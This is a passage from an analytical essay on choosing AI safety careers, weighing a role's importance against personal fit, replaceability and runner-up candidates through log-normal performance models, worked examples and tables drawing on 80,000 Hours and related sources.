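Suppose two researchers each make ten attempts to invent a test that detects deception by AI systems, and developers will use only the best test. The first researcher's tests are always worth 1 unit. The second has a 10% chance of producing a test worth 8 units on each attempt and otherwise produces nothing. The first has the higher average, 1 unit per attempt compared with 0.8. But the first researcher's best test is worth 1, while the second's is worth

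8 × (1 − 0.9¹⁰) = 5.2 units on average.

Counting papers would probably favour the first researcher, even though the second is about five times as valuable. The second also has a 35% chance of producing nothing useful, so an employer who sees only a few attempts could easily make the wrong choice.

According to yams and colleagues, inexperienced Connectors tend to contribute little, while experienced ones can change the direction of the whole field. Iterators contribute sooner and more steadily. The difference in value between average and excellent researchers is therefore probably larger for Connectors than for Iterators.

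### When the worst failure matters most

In security, one serious mistake can cancel out years of good work. Suppose one engineer makes 200 improvements to a company's systems in a year, and each has a 1% chance of leaving a hole that lets someone steal an AI model. Another makes 100 improvements, each with a 0.1% chance. Each improvement adds 1 unit of value, and a theft removes 500.

| | Fast engineer | Careful engineer |
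|---|---|---|
| Value of improvements | 200 | 100 |
| Chance of at least one hole | 87% | 9.5% |
| Expected loss from theft | 433 | 48 |
| Expected net value | −233 | +52 |

The fast engineer completes twice as much work but does more harm than good. A log-normal distribution can't describe net harm because it allows only positive values. Personal fit still matters a great deal in such a job, but it depends more on avoiding serious mistakes than on getting a lot done.

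Evaluations, which test whether an AI system is dangerous, can work the same way. If a tester wrongly reports that a system is safe, a company may release it, and a clever test of some other system doesn't make up for that. But inventing a new kind of evaluation is exploratory research, so the same person may need to be bold when inventing evaluations and very careful when using them to test a system.

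MATS describes a similar division inside leading AI companies. Researchers try out new safety methods, while other engineers build the successful ones into products. A change that makes a product refuse more harmful requests must not make it worse at programming or getting facts right. Companies usually fill these engineering jobs with experienced people who already know their systems.

Operations also includes both kinds of work. Kairos and Constellation distinguish "hard ops", such as finance, law and human resources, from "soft ops", such as managing programmes and finding talented people. In hard ops, a payroll system that works perfectly isn't much better than one that works well, but one that fails can leave staff unpaid. In soft ops, noticing one outstanding candidate or opportunity can matter more than running everything else smoothly.

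### Reliable research teams and exceptional operations leads

Exploratory research also depends on reliable people. If colleagues' mistakes spoil half of the bold researcher's good tests, the chance of success on each attempt falls from 10% to 5%, and the expected value of the best test falls from 5.2 to 3.2 units. A mistake that nobody notices is worse, because developers may then rely on a test that doesn't work. This fits Ahmadpoor and Jones's finding that weaker members' scores predict a research team's impact better than stronger members' scores do.

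Several growing organisations told yams and colleagues that people with strong research vision often seemed less willing to compromise. So when they hired managers for their research teams, they looked first for people who could work well with others, since existing leaders could supply the vision. This is an impression from a few interviews, but it helps explain why an organisation might turn down the candidate with the most original ideas.

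An exceptional person in operations can do far more than prevent failures. 80,000 Hours argues that a chief operating officer affects everyone's output through decisions about hiring, pay and how teams work, and that a good chief of staff frees leaders to focus on their most important decisions. Coefficient Giving says that limited leadership capacity has increasingly constrained its work on global catastrophic risks, and that hiring chiefs of staff has helped. These are opinions of people who do or fund the work, and neither organisation has published a measurement of the effect.

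An exceptional operations lead can add the most when an organisation is growing. 80,000 Hours knows of an AI safety nonprofit that plans to grow from about 40 to 80 staff within a year. Suppose an average operations lead would need two years to manage this and an exceptional one needs only one. If staff numbers rise steadily, the organisation with the exceptional lead gets 140 person-years of work done in the first two years, compared with 120 for the other. The extra 20 person-years is far more than one researcher could add by working harder.

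Most of that gain disappears if the recruits would otherwise have done work 80% as valuable, in which case the lead adds the equivalent of only 4 person-years. If rapid growth leads to poor hiring and unclear responsibilities that make all 80 people 10% less productive, the organisation loses the equivalent of eight people's work every year.

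## When is excelling in a less important role worth more?

We assume for now that recommended AI safety roles differ in importance by up to a factor of three. The choice between two of them then depends on how much better someone would be at the less important one.

### The basic rule

Call the more important role A and the less important one B. If the value of someone's work is importance × performance, B is the better choice when

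importance of A / importance of B < performance in B / performance in A.

If performance is log-normal with the same σ in both roles, the right-hand side equals

exp(σ(z_B − z_A)),

where z_A and z_B are the person's standard scores in the two roles. With a σ of 0.85, someone at the 90th percentile in B and at the median in A performs exp(0.85 × 1.28), or about 3.0, times as well in B. They should choose B unless A is more than three times as important.

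That assumes they know their percentiles. If they have only a forecast, rσ replaces σ, as in the earlier prediction formula. With a predictive correlation, r, of 0.4, the ratio falls from 3.0 to about 1.5. If A were twice as important as B, choosing B based on such a forecast would be a mistake, though it would be right if the forecast were certain.

The table shows how much less important B can be than A before excelling in B is worth less than being at the median in A.

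| σ | 90th percentile in B, perfect forecast | 90th percentile in B, r = 0.4 | 99th percentile in B, r = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 (jobs such as cook) | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 0.5 (engineering) | 1.9 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| 0.85 (research) | 3.0 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| 1.3 (high estimate for research) | 5.3 | 1.9 | 3.4 |

More accurate forecasts let personal fit make up for a much larger difference in importance. 80,000 Hours' older article on personal fit cites a 2016 review in which the best predictors correlated with job performance at about 0.5 to 0.65. With an r of 0.65 and a σ of 0.85, being forecast at the 90th percentile makes up for a twofold difference in importance. But the correlations in 80,000 Hours' current guide are at most 0.42 and cover only the first couple of years in a job, so forecasts of a whole career are probably worse.

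The rule needs a correction when σ differs between the roles. Good luck raises output by more than bad luck lowers it, so people with a median forecast produce more than the median on average. With an r of 0.4, they average 1.35 times the median if σ is 0.85, but only 1.11 times if σ is 0.5. The simplest solution is to define each role's importance as what someone with a median forecast would achieve in it on average, and to measure performance as a multiple of that amount. The importance ratio then includes the correction, and the ratio of expected performance is exp(r_Bσ_Bz_B − r_Aσ_Az_A).

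### Does a small improvement in fit multiply output?

The arithmetic doesn't support 80,000 Hours' suggestion that moving from the 80th percentile to the 90th or 95th could increase a researcher's expected output several-fold.

| Forecast | σ | 80th to 90th percentile | 80th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.85 | 1.5 times | 2.0 times |
| Perfect | 1.3 | 1.8 times | 2.8 times |
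| r = 0.4 | 0.85 | 1.2 times | 1.3 times |
| r = 0.4 | 1.3 | 1.3 times | 1.5 times |

The review behind the claim, by Daniel and Todd, gives similar figures. Scientists at the 80th percentile for career citations have 2.1 times the median, and those at the 90th have 3.1 times, which is about 1.5 times as many. For career papers, the figures are 1.6 and 2.1 times the median, an increase of only about 30%.

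The claim is closer to true for authors on the *New York Times* bestseller list. Under the power law Daniel and Todd use for them, an author at the 95th percentile stays on the list about three times as long as one at the 80th. But nobody knows in advance which authors those will be. If a forecast has an r of 0.4, σ would have to be about 3.4 for expected output to triple between the forecast's 80th and 95th percentiles, and the top 1% would then produce about 86% of the total. That concentration is unlike any measure of research output and closer to that of companies funded by the startup investor Y Combinator, where the top 1% hold more than 80% of the value.

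A gain of 20% or 30% is still worth having if you give up nothing for it, as when two roles are equally important. It isn't enough to justify leaving a role that is twice as important.

### How often is one person so much better at one role?

The basic example has someone at the median in role A and at the 90th percentile in role B. Such people are uncommon when the roles need similar skills. Among people at the median in A, 10% are at or above the 90th percentile in B if the cross-role correlation, ρ, is 0, about 7% if ρ is 0.5, and fewer than 2% if ρ is 0.8.

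This matters most to someone who has tried only one of the roles. Suppose a person knows they are at the 90th percentile in B and has no other evidence about A. People like them are typically at about the 74th percentile in A if ρ is 0.5, and at about the 85th if ρ is 0.8. If σ is 0.85 in both roles, they would typically perform 1.7 times as well in B as in A when ρ is 0.5, and 1.2 times as well when ρ is 0.8. Wrongly assuming that they would be at the median in A would raise the estimate to 3.0 times.

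### Percentiles from different groups

People also misjudge their fit by comparing percentiles from different groups. In an example from 80,000 Hours, a student is in the top quarter of a graduate class, and half the class goes on to academic jobs. If those are the best half, the student will be an average academic. Their percentile falls from the 75th to the 50th only because the weaker half has left. With a σ of 0.85, someone who compared the two percentiles directly would think the student had become 44% less productive.

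The same problem arises with selective AI safety programmes. MATS has about 2,200 applicants for about 120 places. If it ranked them perfectly, someone at the 90th percentile of applicants would miss a place, and the median person admitted would be at about the 97th percentile. An average MATS participant might therefore be a better researcher than someone in the top tenth of a less selective group.

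A fair comparison ranks a person against people who already do each job, because the importance ratio also compares those jobs. Someone who knows only their rank among applicants or students needs to allow for how many of them will drop out, and for how much luck affected their own results.

### Who would do the job otherwise?

So far the rule counts everything a person produces, including work that someone else would have done in their place. Suppose role A has an importance of 3 and a person would perform at 1.0 in it, while role B has an importance of 1 and they would perform at 3.0. Both roles are worth 3 units under this rule. If the runner-up would perform at 0.9 in A and 2.0 in B, the person adds 3 × (1.0 − 0.9) = 0.3 units by taking A and 3.0 − 2.0 = 1.0 unit by taking B, so B is better. But if the runner-up in B would perform at 2.9, the person adds only 0.1 units there, and A is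 better.

This calculation can make almost any competitive job look pointless. 80,000 Hours' *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) apologises for sometimes presenting the idea too simply, which may have discouraged people from taking valuable jobs, including at 80,000 Hours. It gives three reasons why a person may add more than they think: the employer may not find anyone else at the same salary, the best candidate may be much better than the next, and the runner-up becomes free to do other useful work.

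A fuller formula for the value someone adds is

importance × (P − f × (1 − d) × R).

P is the person's own performance, R is the runner-up's, and f is the chance that the employer would fill the job with someone else. The last term, d, is the fraction of the runner-up's contribution that is not lost, because they do something else instead. It should also account for anyone the runner-up displaces by taking another job.

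In the first example, f was 1 and d was 0, and the person added 0.3 units in A and 1.0 in B. If d is 0.8 in both roles, they add 2.5 in A and 2.6 in B, so it hardly matters which they choose. If d is 0 but job A has a 50% chance of staying empty, they add 1.65 in A, which makes it the better choice. A candidate can ask an employer what it would do if they turned the job down. What the runner-up would do often matters more, but it is much harder to find out.

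People who share the same goals can sometimes coordinate instead of guessing. 80,000 Hours' *Should you play to your comparative advantage when choosing your career?* gives the example of Dave and Carlie. Dave takes the research job because he loses 3 units of impact by doing so, while Carlie would lose 5.

### Are top candidates replaceable when many people apply?

Having more applicants for a job can narrow or widen the gap between the best candidate and the runner-up, depending on how ability is distributed. 80,000 Hours' *How replaceable are the top candidates in large hiring rounds?* (2019) simulated this by drawing applicants at random. As the number of applicants rose, the gap shrank when ability followed a bell curve and stayed roughly constant when it was log-normal with a σ of 0.4. With a large enough σ, the gap grew, because a larger group was more likely to include someone exceptional.

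The table shows typical values for a σ of 0.85, if the employer can rank applicants perfectly.

| Applicants | Best applicant (median = 1) | Runner-up | Gap | Runner-up's output as a share of the best's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.7 | 2.3 | 1.4 | 63% |
| 100 | 8.4 | 6.2 | 2.2 | 74% |
| 1,000 | 15.7 | 12.3 | 3.4 | 78% |

80,000 Hours concludes that the top candidate becomes less replaceable as more people apply. This is true of the output gap between the top candidate and the runner-up, which the decision rule uses. But the runner-up's output also rises as a share of the top candidate's, so the common intuition that more applicants make the top candidate more replaceable is partly right.

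Both results describe the best applicant, and it is harder to be the best in a larger round. If applicants' scores follow a bell curve, someone two standard deviations above average has about an 81% chance of beating nine others, but about a 10% chance of beating 99.

Hiring errors also shrink the gap considerably, as 80,000 Hours found when it added them to the model. If the employer's ranking has a correlation of 0.4 with applicants' actual productivity, the top-ranked of 100 applicants can expect to produce only about 13% more than the second, because some applicants rank first by luck.

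Employers think the gap is larger. In Rethink Priorities' survey of effective altruism leaders, the median respondent thought that leaving a job empty would be five times as bad as hiring the second choice for a junior job, and four times as bad for a senior one. This implies that the second choice is worth 80% as much as the first choice in a junior job and 75% as much in a senior one. For a σ of 0.85 to produce this gap among 100 applicants, r would have to be between about 0.7 and 0.9, which is implausibly high. With only ten serious applicants, an r of 0.5 to 0.6 would be enough. Some respondents may also have subtracted the salary from each candidate's value, which would make the gap a larger share of what was left.

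People's choices about which jobs to apply for can make applicants more alike, because those who would do badly often don't apply and the most able may want a more senior job. But 80,000 Hours has often had to persuade its best candidates to apply, so a longer search may find better people than the model suggests.

An employer that hires ten people at once replaces anyone who drops out with the eleventh candidate. In the model from 80,000 Hours, the gap between the tenth and eleventh candidates is only a twentieth of the gap between the first and second. The last person admitted to a large fellowship therefore adds very little by taking the place, at least at first, while the best person in the group adds a lot. Fellows can't be sure where they rank, so an average fellow shouldn't assume that their place would have gone to someone almost as good.

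Applying for a role also takes time away from other work. *Advice to pivot into AI safety is reasonably failure prone* argues that for heavily contested roles, a person has to be enough better than the alternatives to justify the effort. Suppose someone gives up half a year of work worth 1 unit a year for a 10% chance of a job in which they would add 0.5 units a year for five years. They lose 0.5 units and gain 0.25 on average. With a 30% chance, the average gain would be 0.75 units, and the attempt would be worthwhile. A later version of the post, *Advice to pivot into AI safety is likely miscalibrated*, says that nobody can tell whether career advice gets this tradeoff right without data on success rates and candidate quality, which aren't available.

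### Two worked cases

A mathematician is choosing between experimental and theoretical AI safety research. She thinks experimental research is 1.5 times as important. After short projects in both, her mentors forecast that she would be at the median in experimental research and at the 95th percentile in theory.

An engineer is choosing between protecting an AI company's models from theft and building software tools for researchers. He thinks the security job is 2.5 times as important. He expects to be at the 70th percentile in security and at the 90th in building tools.

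Suppose r is 0.5 for all four forecasts, and σ is 0.85 in research and 0.5 in engineering. The mathematician's expected performance in theory is then exp(0.5 × 0.85 × 1.64), or 2.0. The performance of the runners-up is an assumption.

| | Experimental research | Theoretical research | Security | Research tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance | 1.5 | 1 | 2.5 | 1 |
| Forecast percentile | 50th | 95th | 70th | 90th |
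| Expected performance | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.14 | 1.38 |
| Importance × performance | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.9 | 1.4 |
| Runner-up's expected performance | 0.95 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 1.25 |
| Value added if d = 0 | 0.08 | 0.4 | 0.35 | 0.13 |
| Value added if d = 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.4 | 1.9 | 0.9 |

The mathematician should choose theory, the less important role. Her advantage in theory is unusual. If ρ is 0.5, only about 3% of people at the median in experimental research would be at or above the 95th percentile in theory, so she has reason to check the forecast before relying on it. Experimental research would have the higher importance × performance if r were below about 0.29, or if it were more than twice as important as theory.

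The engineer should choose security, even though he would be better at building tools. His expected performance is only 1.2 times as high in tools, which can't make up for security being 2.5 times as important. Even a perfect forecast would raise the performance ratio to only about 1.5.

His choice is more sensitive to how well the runner-up would perform. If the other candidate for the security job would perform at 1.1 instead of 1.0, he would add only 0.1 units there when d is 0, slightly less than in tools. But when d is 0.6, he would still add about twice as much in security as in tools. A small difference between two candidates should therefore rarely determine which role to choose, unless the runner-up would do nothing useful elsewhere.

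### Do importance and performance really multiply?

Multiplication implies that someone who performs half as well achieves half as much. Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours objected in a discussion of career choice that people who are a bad fit can easily do harm, especially in work on risks to human survival. They may also become demoralised and put others off joining the field.

Suppose someone would perform at half the median level in a policy job with an importance of 3. Multiplying performance by importance gives 1.5 units a year, more than the 1 unit they would produce as a median performer in a job with an importance of 1. But if their weak performance creates a 2% chance each year of a mistake that does 50 units of damage, the expected loss is 1 unit a year. That reduces the value of the policy job to 0.5 units a year, which makes the less important job better. Where mistakes can do this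 much damage, it makes sense to rule out roles someone would do badly before multiplying performance by importance.

Excelling can also be worth more than the multiplication suggests because, as 80,000 Hours argues, success brings connections, credibility and money that a person can use later. If excelling in a less important role gave someone an extra 20% chance of moving, after five years, to a job where they would add 5 more units a year for another five years, that chance would be worth 5 units on average, or 0.5 a year over the decade. This can decide a close case, though the same reasoning applies to a more important role if it offers experience that is harder to get elsewhere.

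### What if importance varies far more than fit?

The rule favours fit only when importance ratios are fairly small. In *If Causes Differ Astronomically in Cost-Effectiveness, Then Personal Fit In Career Choice*, Dickens (2020) imagines someone whose work on one cause is worth as much as giving it $100 million a year. If another cause were more than a million times as good, they would do more good by taking a minimum-wage job and giving the second cause $100 a year. Dickens doubts that causes differ so much and concludes that fit matters.

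Carl Shulman replied that rejecting astronomical differences isn't enough, because causes could still differ by a factor of 100 or 1,000. He is right that fit can't make up for gaps that large. With a σ of 0.85 and a perfect forecast, someone at the median in A would have to be in the top one in 300 in B to make up for a tenfold difference in importance, and in about the top one in 30 million to make up for a hundredfold difference.

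Another commenter thought that differences between causes usually outweigh fit, but that jobs within a cause are similar enough for fit to matter more. In the 2018 survey of effective altruism leaders, the highest median value for an AI safety path was less than twice the lowest. This gives some support to the claim about jobs within a cause, though medians can hide much larger gaps.

Uncertainty about importance reduces the ratio someone should act on, just as uncertainty about fit does. Suppose a person is 70% confident that A is ten times as important as B, and sees a 30% chance of the reverse. If the less important role is worth 1 in either case, A is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 1 = 7.3 on average and B is worth 3.7, so they should treat A as about twice as important. With 90% confidence, the ratio would be nearly five, which is more than any forecast in the first table with an r of 0.4 could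 offset.

*Two views on impact*, a 2026 draft essay, goes further and suggests that someone's position among others in their role can easily outweigh up to a tenfold difference in importance between roles. That is too optimistic for a choice based on forecasts. With r = 0.4 and σ = 0.85, even a forecast at the 99th percentile makes up for only a 2.2-fold difference.

The essay also gives a good argument against relying on fit. It would be surprising if the most valuable work were also the work a person most enjoys. Someone who wants to take role B may overestimate how good they would be at it and underestimate how important role A is. If each error is a factor of 1.3, the roles can look equally valuable when A is really 1.7 times as valuable.
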